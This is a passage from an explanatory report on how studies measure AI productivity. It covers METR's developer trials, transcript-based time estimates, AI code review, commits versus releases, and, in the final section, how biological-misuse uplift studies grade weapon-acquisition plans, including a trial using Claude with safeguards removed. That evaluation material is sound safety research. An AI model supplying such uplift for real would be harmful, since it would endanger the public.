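A study that uses keystrokes as its target outcome should count the actions people actually take, including selections and corrections. Before he tried SpeakFaster, the second man with ALS had keystroke savings of −14%, meaning he pressed more keys than his finished sentences had characters. A simulation that assumed error-free typing would not have shown this.

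## Time on task

Time on task includes time spent reading and waiting, which keystroke counts miss. Researchers still have to decide whose time to count, when to stop timing, and how to count time when people work on several things at once.

### What each clock leaves out

Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand, and a colleague needs 10 minutes to review the fix. With an AI agent, the programmer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, leaves the agent running for 30, and spends 15 checking its code. The colleague then spends 20 minutes on the review and finds a fault, which the programmer repairs in 10.

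| What the study counts | By hand | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to submission | 60 min | 50 min | −17% |
| Her working time up to submission | 60 min | 20 min | −67% |
| Her working time, including repair | 60 min | 30 min | −50% |
| Everyone's working time | 70 min | 50 min | −29% |

Every row except the top one assumes that she did other useful work while the agent ran. If she just waited, everyone's time with AI adds up to 80 minutes, 14% more than by hand.

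The recording method affects what a study counts as time on task. A stopwatch works well in a laboratory, where people do one task from start to finish, but researchers usually stop it at submission and so miss time spent fixing the work later. Screen recordings show whether someone was typing, reading or waiting, but they take a long time to label, and a still screen could mean that the person was thinking or had left the desk.

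Software logs cost almost nothing, but researchers have to infer working time from scattered events. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) counted a ten-minute window as working time if the user typed at least one message to a coding agent during it. If a programmer typed instructions in one window and spent the next checking the code without typing to the agent, this method would count 10 minutes of work instead of 20. But someone who typed one short message every ten minutes all morning would appear to have worked the whole time.

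Self-reported times can count thinking away from the screen and leave out breaks, but they depend on memory. Researchers can also have an AI model estimate times from a conversation transcript. This lets them study work that nobody timed, but the transcript doesn't include what the person did outside the conversation.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

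The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They submitted each finished task for the project's normal review and reported how long they had worked on it before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

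The developers fixed their task lists before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive with AI by splitting one task into three. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, those estimates would be equivalent to 76 and 80 minutes, but the measured time was equivalent to 119. Experts' forecasts were further off. On average, 34 economists expected a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists expected 38%.

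Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error.

The percentage change in time is eᵇ − 1. The equation includes the forecasts to adjust for how hard each task was. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, so a simple comparison of averages, without this adjustment, gives a slowdown of 34%. Forecast and actual times had correlations of about 0.6, so the developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, even though they were wrong about whether AI would help.

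The developers' self-reported times appear to have been accurate. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the reports and 25% according to the recordings. But to say how much faster AI had made them, the developers also had to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and nobody did a task both ways. Answering a questionnaire about speed requires that comparison, so accurate time reports don't make answers about speed-up trustworthy.

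The trial counted time spent on changes after review, which ordinary timing misses. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on these changes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. For 27 tasks without a completed review, Becker and colleagues used the average for that condition. When they instead assumed an hour of repair in one condition and none in the other, the estimated slowdown was still 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour. Developers failed to complete seven of their assigned tasks without AI and six with it, and those who completed all their tasks showed a slowdown of 21%. The times left out the reviewers' work and any faults found after the code was accepted.

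Waiting for the AI can't explain the slowdown either. In recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for output, or roughly 5 of the 119 minutes. Without that wait they would still have been 14% slower. They spent another 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI produced, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its proposals.

The developers may have done more thorough work with AI, since they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, though that difference could be due to chance. But those who said AI had widened the scope of their tasks were slowed less than the others, which is evidence against thoroughness as the explanation for the slowdown. Some developers found the work less tiring with AI, a benefit that task times don't measure, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

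Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from experts who know their code well to other developers, or from the AI tools of early 2025 to later ones. The trial was also too small to reveal much about subgroups. Only one developer initially reported more than 50 hours of practice in Cursor, and that developer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. When a second developer corrected their reported experience and joined the group, the group's gain fell to roughly zero.

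### The follow-up reported in 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as programmers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole programming tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. In the trial, 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, worked on over 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
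|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up results are consistent with AI having no effect. The evidence of a change since the first trial is somewhat stronger. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the gap between +19% and −18% is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance. Better tools may explain the change, but so may the fact that only some of the original developers returned, or that METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

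METR believes AI probably did speed up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, based on conversations with participants. But it calls its own data an unreliable signal of the current effect, for reasons that mostly make AI look less helpful than it is:

| Problem | Estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect large gains refuse to take part | Too small |
| Participants hold back tasks on which they expect large gains | Too small |
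| Participants abandon long tasks when they can't use AI | Too small |
| Participants run agents in parallel and report elapsed time | Too small |
| Participants run agents in parallel and leave out switching and supervision | Too large |
| Work with AI is more thorough | Too small |
| Work with AI is worse | Too large |

The most serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made them less willing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

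Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial would measure no saving. If the developer submits it, a regression on the logarithm of time, as in the first trial, would still estimate a saving of only about 21%, because it weights all tasks equally, regardless of length.

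Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour without AI and half take five, and AI halves both times. If developers abandon every five-hour task they have to do without AI, finished tasks average one hour without AI and 1.5 hours with it. AI then appears to make people 50% slower. Adjusting for forecasts would correct the error in this example, but it wouldn't help if developers gave up on tasks that turned out harder than they had expected.

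Time per task is hard to interpret when developers run several agents in parallel. A developer who finishes two four-hour tasks in an eight-hour day might finish three with agents, each taking five hours from start to finish because the tasks overlap. Time per task has then risen by 25%, even though the developer finished 50% more tasks. Participants told METR that they found it hard to report their time when working this way. If they counted only the minutes they spent typing instructions, the speedup would look too large.

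Differences in quality could also bias the estimate in either direction. Some participants said AI affected the quality of their code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Extra tests take time to write but may save time later, while a quick fix without documentation does the opposite.

METR is considering several new designs. It could randomly assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody would then have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise because developers differ so much. Giving everyone the same tasks would also stop people from choosing what to submit, though they would no longer be doing their own work. A shorter trial with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI.

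### Time savings estimated from transcripts

When people won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, did this for 100,000 conversations with Claude. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the task and how many minutes the user had spent on it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the average time saving was 80%.

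Both times are estimates, and an error in either changes the saving. If a task is estimated to take a professional 90 minutes without AI and the user 18 minutes with it, the saving is 80%. If the professional would actually have needed 45 minutes, the saving is 60%. If the user also spent 18 minutes checking the answer outside the conversation, it falls to 20%. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they can't account for such checking and that their figures may therefore be too high.

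One test compared Claude's estimates of time without AI with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That's impressive, since Claude had only the title and description of each task. But a correlation doesn't show that estimates are right on average, because doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. Claude tended to overestimate, which makes time savings look larger.

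Anthropic then extended the result to the whole economy. METR summarises the calculation as

gain in output ≈ share of work affected × ln(speed-up) = 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177.

The 0.11 means that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of the tasks in O\*NET, the catalogue of occupations, weighted by wages. An 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast. METR puts the result at roughly 17% more output, which, spread over ten years, is close to Anthropic's own figure of 1.8% a year. The calculation is Cunningham's formula with ε = 1, which means people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of task.

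METR objects that the 11% refers to broad categories of work, while the 80% comes from the particular requests people bring to Claude. Suppose a translator spends 90% of her translating time on contracts, which AI doesn't speed up, and 10% on routine emails, which it makes five times as fast. The transcripts contain only the emails, so AI appears to make all of her translation five times as fast. If every category were like this, the gain in output would be 0.011 × ln 5, or less than 2%.

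She might also start translating emails that she would once have ignored. Her total time on translation could stay the same, so the time share alone wouldn't reveal the change. METR doesn't estimate how much people shift towards such tasks, so its argument shows that the 17% could be far too high, but not how much too high it is.

Claude's frequent failures gave Anthropic a different reason to revise its estimate in January 2026. On its chat service, Claude succeeded on about 70% of tasks that needed less than a high-school education and 66% of college-level ones. Adjusting for reliability reduced the estimated gain from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year. Failures reduce the time saved because people may have to do the work anyway. If AI takes a fifth of the usual time but fails on one task in three, and people then do those tasks by hand, the average time is 0.20 + 0.33 = 0.53 of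 the original, so the saving drops from 80% to 47%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* called this a cut in the company's forecast, but Anthropic had said that the original figure wasn't a prediction. That figure was based on the assumptions that AI would stop improving and that the whole economy would adopt it within ten years.

The revision came before METR's objection and doesn't answer it. METR notes that Anthropic's later work considers different degrees of substitution between O\*NET tasks but still assumes the same speed-up for all work within each task. Anthropic acknowledges that users choose what to bring to Claude, so its success rates may be too high for work in general. The *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) adds that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and get successful responses more often. A rising success rate could therefore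 reflect more experienced users as well as better models.

METR's own transcript study roughly measured time with AI, using the ten-minute windows, and had a model estimate only the time without it. Across 5,305 transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026, people appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI as without it. The model's estimates excluded failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

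METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. Staff estimated how long 34 of the samples would have taken without AI, and the model's estimates were usually longer. In one person's sample, about half of eight pull requests were work they wouldn't have done without AI. The person who saved the most time ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.5 or fewer for everyone else. This suggests that trials in which people do one task at a time may miss part of the benefit, although the extra tasks may also be less valuable.

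Transcripts also cover only part of the working day. In an example from METR, someone spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speed-up is 2.5 times. This figure measures uplift on new tasks, so it probably overstates the gain in value.

### When the job is to check work

Time is a particularly risky outcome measure when the task is to check something, because a reviewer can save time by looking less closely. Suppose ten code changes each contain one bug. A reviewer working alone spends 30 minutes on each change and catches eight of the bugs. With an AI summary, the reviewer spends 10 minutes on each and catches five. Review time falls by two-thirds, from 5 hours to 1.7. But if every missed bug takes two hours to fix later, the total time for reviewing and fixing rises from 9 hours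 to 11.7.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. It compared each project's reviews from before the project had any LLM reviewer with reviews from after it began using LLMs that comment on code and, later, agents that can also run tools and look up context. It measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed.

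They judged quality by six warning signs, which they call review smells:

- The decision took more than two days.
- The same reviewer handled at least half of the author's pull requests.
- The change was longer than 500 lines.
- Reviewers asked for changes more than three times.
- The pull request lacked a description or background information.
- Nobody except the author took part.

The table compares reviews before any LLM reviewer with those after a project began using agents. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

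| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Projects | Days per 1,000 lines | Reviews with a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5, then 6.0* | 83.8%, then 85.8% |
| Heavily from the start, with LLMs | 22% | 5.4, then 5.3 | 83.6%, then 88.0%* |
| Rapidly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4, then 5.9* | 81.0%, then 83.5% |

Reviews became faster in two groups, and the warning signs didn't become rarer in any group. But the speed measure includes the time a pull request waits for someone to look at it, so it doesn't show how much work reviewers did. It is also calculated per thousand lines of code, so a 100-line change that gets a decision in one day counts as 10 days, and a 200-line change that gets one in the same time counts as 5. If AI makes code longer, review looks faster even when every decision takes as long as before. Zhong and colleagues found that reviews involving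 agents were more likely to cover large changes in the two groups where review sped up, although the share of changes over 500 lines stayed flat overall.

The evidence on quality is also weak. Across the periods with AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of reviews by humans alone had a warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference comes from pull request authors repeatedly having the same reviewer, which happened in 16% of human-only reviews, 60% of those with LLMs and 53% of those with agents. A project that has one AI comment on every pull request will show this sign even if its reviews are no worse. A slow decision also counts as a warning sign, so the quality measure partly reflects speed. None of the signs measures whether reviewers missed a bug.

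Some of the reviews suggest that people were checking less. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases and posted a summary, and the human replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project accepted the change. That may have been a sensible decision based on a good summary, but researchers would have to follow the code after acceptance to find out.

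*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked at what happened after pull requests were accepted at one company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. The company accepted AI-written pull requests at the same rate as others, but the study notes that acceptance is a weak measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automatic. Late in the study, the company began using AI to review and approve some changes, which shortened the wait for human review. Pull requests that undo an earlier change rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though people may not yet have found every fault.

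Reviewers' opinions are more favourable. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But people who used AI more for reviews didn't report less difficulty with the volume of code they had to review. METR's first trial is a good reason not to rely on such beliefs about speed.

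Researchers could measure reviewing more directly in a randomised trial by planting known faults in some of the code changes. They would compare reviewers with and without AI on how many faults they catch, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. They would remove the planted faults before anyone released the code.

### When time is a sound outcome

Time is a sound outcome when both groups do the same tasks to the same standard and the study counts all the labour. Researchers should settle the list of tasks before assigning AI and have blinded graders judge whether the work is acceptable. They should count everyone's hours, including those of reviewers and people who repair the work later, and the time spent on unfinished tasks. METR's 2025 trial came close to meeting these conditions, but it didn't count reviewers' hours.

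If people run several agents at once, researchers can assign whole days or weeks, rather than single tasks, to each condition. They can then measure throughput on the listed tasks without deciding which task each minute belongs to. The periods need to be long enough for people to finish what they start, or work begun with AI may carry over into a period without it.

Time spent fixing faults later is the hardest to count, because faults can take months to appear. A study that ends before then can still report how many extra faults would cancel out the time saved. If AI saves 20 minutes per task and each fault takes two hours to fix, one extra fault for every six tasks cancels out the saving.

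## From code written to software released

Software is a good place to look for surrogate gaps, because the systems programmers use to share code log almost every stage of the work. Researchers usually count four things:

- **Commit:** a set of related code changes that a programmer records together.
- **Pull request:** a proposal to add one or more commits to a project's main code.
- **Merge:** the step that adds them, usually after a colleague's review.
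- **Release:** a numbered version of the software, packaged for people to use.

Counts of commits and pull requests measure activity, as does the share of their own code that AI companies say AI writes. A release is closer to finished work, but it can still be a poor stand-in if nobody uses the software.

### How the gain shrinks from stage to stage

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted AI coding tools. They compared autocomplete with interactive agents, which write and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a finished pull request.

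Nobody assigned these tools at random, so the paper used a matched event study. It paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had made a pull request on the same date a year earlier. It then divided each person's weekly output by their own average before that date and compared how the two changed. People often try new tools when they are busy, and pairing them with someone equally busy avoids mistaking the busy spell for an effect of AI. Using the previous year reduces the risk that the comparison group was using the same tools undetected.

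The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

If a study of interactive agents measured lines of code in place of releases, the surrogate gap would be 721 percentage points, compared with 89 points if it measured commits.

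The paper's headline figures are cumulative gains of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases for someone who adopts all three kinds of tool. These are roughly the sums of the rows above, so they combine results from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with results from others who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents add nothing to the total for releases because they can't publish releases.

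Each figure is also an average of individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. This matters because less active developers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active.

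The rows don't all describe the same people either. To calculate a percentage change in releases, Demirer and colleagues needed developers who had made at least one release in the weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users. If people who make releases are unusually active, part of the drop between commits and releases comes from the change in sample. That part is probably small, since the paper finds a similar pattern across levels of prior activity.

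The results differ a lot by product. Users of OpenAI's Codex made 94% more commits of their own but only 0.2% more releases, with a margin of error of about eight points. For Claude Code users, the increases were 199% in commits and 29% in releases.

The study checked for bias by applying the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting gain in commits, while people who began using Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a 23% gain. Even if that entire 23% were bias, interactive agents would still have raised commits by about 86%. The estimate for autocomplete is also fairly close to the 26% found in earlier field experiments. But the effects of the two products without AI also faded somewhat from stage to stage, so the method itself may account for a little of the similar fading seen with AI tools.

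### Why unlimited code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model. Each stage of production combines material from the stage before with human work, such as design or review. If neither can easily replace the other, the scarcer one limits what comes out. When AI multiplies the material by a factor A and human work stays the same,

output with AI / output without AI = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

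Here θ is the weight of the material, meaning the percentage by which output rises when the amount of material rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily material and human work replace each other. When σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The model treats σ as constant, and the paper's estimate is 0.25.

In a single stage where material and human work have equal weight, θ is 0.5. If AI raises the amount of code by 741%, A is 8.41. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3 and A^ρ is about 0.0017. Output is then [0.5 × 0.0017 + 0.5]^(−1/3), or about 1.26 times what it was.

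More code barely changes this result, because A^ρ is already close to zero. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on σ:

| Increase in code | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +10% | +11% | +12% |
| 100% | +21% | +33% | +46% |
| 741% | +26% | +79% | +280% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +100% | Unlimited |

The three columns are nearly the same for a small increase in code. A study of a weak AI tool therefore provides little evidence about σ, and extrapolating from it to a much stronger tool could give badly wrong results.

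The paper's model has several of these stages, and each stage's output becomes the material for the next. The model fits the autocomplete results best when σ is about 0.25 and θ is about 0.75. With those values, a 228% increase in code leads to increases of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. These figures are close to the autocomplete column above, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five results, so the good fit isn't strong evidence for the model.

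With the same values, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%, but interactive agents raised them by 20%. If the model is right, these agents must also help with the stages after writing code. The paper draws the same conclusion from the agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests.

The formula also assumes that people do as much reviewing and design as before. Output would rise further if developers spent the saved time on review, but they may review less instead. A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, cited by Scientific American, indicates that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less on reviewing contributions and other project management.

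### More apps, no more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps to see whether the extra software reached anyone. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by 2026. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to 42,000 a month in January 2025, and have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

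Although the number of new apps rose, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The abstract describes this as a finding about four marketplaces, but the paper has no usage data for one of them, SourceForge.

The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The paper concludes that the extra apps aren't giving people software that suits them better, but this evidence is too weak to show that. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. People may also value an app they built only for themselves, even if nobody else downloads it.

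The extra apps may be worse, or they may be competing for people's limited attention. The paper acknowledges that its data can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters when studying whether AI makes programmers more capable, because a crowded market can hide a real increase in what programmers produce.

### What happened inside companies

GitHub's public projects leave out most commercial software. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells analytics about software teams, and cover more than 700 companies and 700,000 employees from 2021 to March 2026. The study compares each company before and after it introduced AI agents.

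| Measure | Change after agents arrived |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Completed issues and epics | No significant change |
| Time from pull request to merge | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

An issue is a single task in a company's tracking software, and an epic is a large feature made up of many issues. The number of completed issues would be misleading if companies had started putting more work into each one. According to UA.News' *Study*, another account of the research, Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of these tasks.

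Neither account gives the margin of error for completed issues and epics, so the result may not rule out a useful increase in finished features.

Lines of code rose far less here than in the GitHub study. This is probably because company totals include employees who rarely use agents, while the GitHub figures average the percentage gains of people who chose to adopt agents, many of whom had written little code before.

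Because pull requests wait longer to be merged, more work is unfinished at any time. If they arrive and leave at a steady rate, the number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. With 23% more pull requests and a 49% longer wait, that number grows by about 83% (1.23 × 1.49 ≈ 1.83). But the longer queue can't by itself explain why companies didn't complete more issues. Unless the queue keeps growing or reviewers reject a larger share, companies also merge about 23% more pull requests each month. The extra ones may repair earlier changes, split an issue into more pieces, or do work that nobody entered in the tracker.

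The 35% rise in comments per pull request doesn't necessarily mean that people reviewed each change more closely, because AI tools wrote about 23% of review comments. If the rise includes AI comments, and there were none before, comments from people rose by only about 4%. Still, human reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests for changes, which suggests that the code needed more work.

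Open-source data seem to contradict the slowdown. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, for instance, finds that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that developers may give some agents simpler tasks, which need less review. The two findings are also compatible because a longer queue delays everyone's pull requests, so comparing agents' and people's requests in the same queue can't reveal the delay.

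Some projects also merge changes with hardly any checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source pull requests that people had written with AI and found that 79% of the merged ones had received no review or comment from anyone else. A merge in such a project is weaker evidence that the work is acceptable than a merge that a colleague has approved.

### The company that doubled its pull requests

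At the company with the "2x" mandate, an activity measure became a target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Hao He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

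AI use probably caused only part of this. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI, at the level of use reached in April 2026, had multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which average over the whole period since adoption, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The gain was 44% in projects created since 2022 and a non-significant 12% in older ones, which fits the slowdown METR found in its first trial on mature projects.

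The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Repairs are harder to rule out as a cause of the rise in pull requests. If a team makes 100 changes and then 30 more to fix bugs in them, its pull requests rise by 30% although it has finished no extra work. At this company, pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features. The study had no issue-tracker data to show whether the fixes addressed old bugs or new ones.

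The study describes the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The company's total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so about five times as many went unmerged as before. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly.

Reviewing changed much more than these rates did, so the rates are weaker evidence of quality. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines of code also declined in a larger set of pull requests, even for changes with no trace of AI. Longer changes could lower that ratio even if reviewers paid as much attention as before, but they don't explain the fall in reviews at He's company.

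None of this shows whether the company shipped more useful software. Its pull requests doubled, but that is compatible with Chen and Stratton's finding that completed features didn't clearly increase.

### Are releases the right yardstick?

AI may have made programmers much more productive without a matching rise in releases yet, because releases take time. In the GitHub study, the effect on releases built up gradually, so it may have kept growing after the 30 weeks studied. Chen and Stratton's results are some evidence against a short lag. Jellyfish reports that an earlier version of their study, with data from 500 companies, found no significant increase in features, and the version with data to March 2026 didn't find one either. But many of those companies had only recently adopted agents.

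Releases also vary greatly in size. One may only correct a spelling mistake, while another may contain a year's work. A team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will show no increase in releases even if each version has twice as many features, while a team that releases automatically after every merge will show an increase whenever it splits its work into smaller changes. Release counts are most informative for projects that publish when a planned set of features is ready.

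The GitHub and marketplace data also can't include internal software, such as a tool that a bank builds for its own staff. Chen and Stratton's data cover work that companies track, whether or not they sell the result, but not the small program an analyst writes to tidy her own spreadsheets. Such programs may be common now that people can produce them in minutes, although many are probably Cadillac tasks with little value.

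Quality could have improved without raising any of these counts. Jellyfish suggests that developers may be spending the time they save on testing, more careful review or maintenance they had neglected. The company has an interest in showing that AI tools are worthwhile, but its suggestion is reasonable, and the existing studies can't test it well. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how many people downloaded or rated an app. Researchers could learn more by recording the faults that users report in the year after release.

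All three studies are observational, so something other than AI may explain part of their results. A company might introduce agents just as it begins a large project, which would raise its code output anyway. This problem affects the size of the gains in commits and releases more than the gap between them, provided the project would have raised both in similar proportions, which is unlikely if it was far from finished.

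Some researchers try to improve the count by weighting each piece of work. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged pull requests from OpenAI's public Codex project. These estimates give a large feature more weight than a small correction. But the method measures uplift on new tasks, which tends to overstate the gain in value, and it counts fixing AI's mistakes as useful work.

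A trial could avoid several of these problems by fixing each team's list of features in advance and randomising access to AI by month. Researchers would count the features that users accept, and log commits, merges and review hours to see where any extra code gets stuck.

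## Studies of biological and cyber misuse

A company that releases an AI system needs to know whether the system would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Studies can't let participants do either for real, so researchers use stand-in measures, some closer to the actual harm than others.

| Outcome, from furthest to nearest | What the study records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
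| Quiz accuracy | Correct answers to technical questions | Planning and practical work |
| Graded written plan | Experts' scores for a plan that nobody carries out | Practical work, including mistakes people could find and fix along the way |
| Time taken | Hours or days until people finish a task | People who never finish |
| Steps completed | How far people get through a safe procedure | Whether they would finish |
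| Success in a harmless proxy | Whether people finish a safe procedure that needs similar skills | Obtaining materials, avoiding detection and using the result |

Time saved is the hardest measure to rank by closeness to harm, because an hour saved on a quiz is much further from harm than a week saved in a laboratory.

### Early studies of written plans

The first studies mostly graded plans. OpenAI's 2024 paper *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. If half of each group had AI, each comparison was between two sets of 25 people, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations but not much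 less.

RAND's study of the same year had even less data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. Experts' ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). With so few teams, this result rules out only a very large effect, and it applies to models from summer 2023.

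Anthropic found a larger difference in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

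A ratio of rubric scores is hard to interpret because it depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. Suppose the group without AI averages 20 points and the group with AI averages 50, a ratio of 2.5. If the graders add an easy section on which everyone scores 20, the averages become 40 and 70 and the ratio falls to 1.75, although the difference is still 30 points. Even the difference is a poor measure of danger unless someone has shown what score a plan needs before it could work.

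### Two results from 2026

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to conflict on how much AI helps beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners at a computer, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a laboratory.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
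|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main outcome | Accuracy on eight sets of biology tasks | Completing three laboratory tasks |
| Result without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
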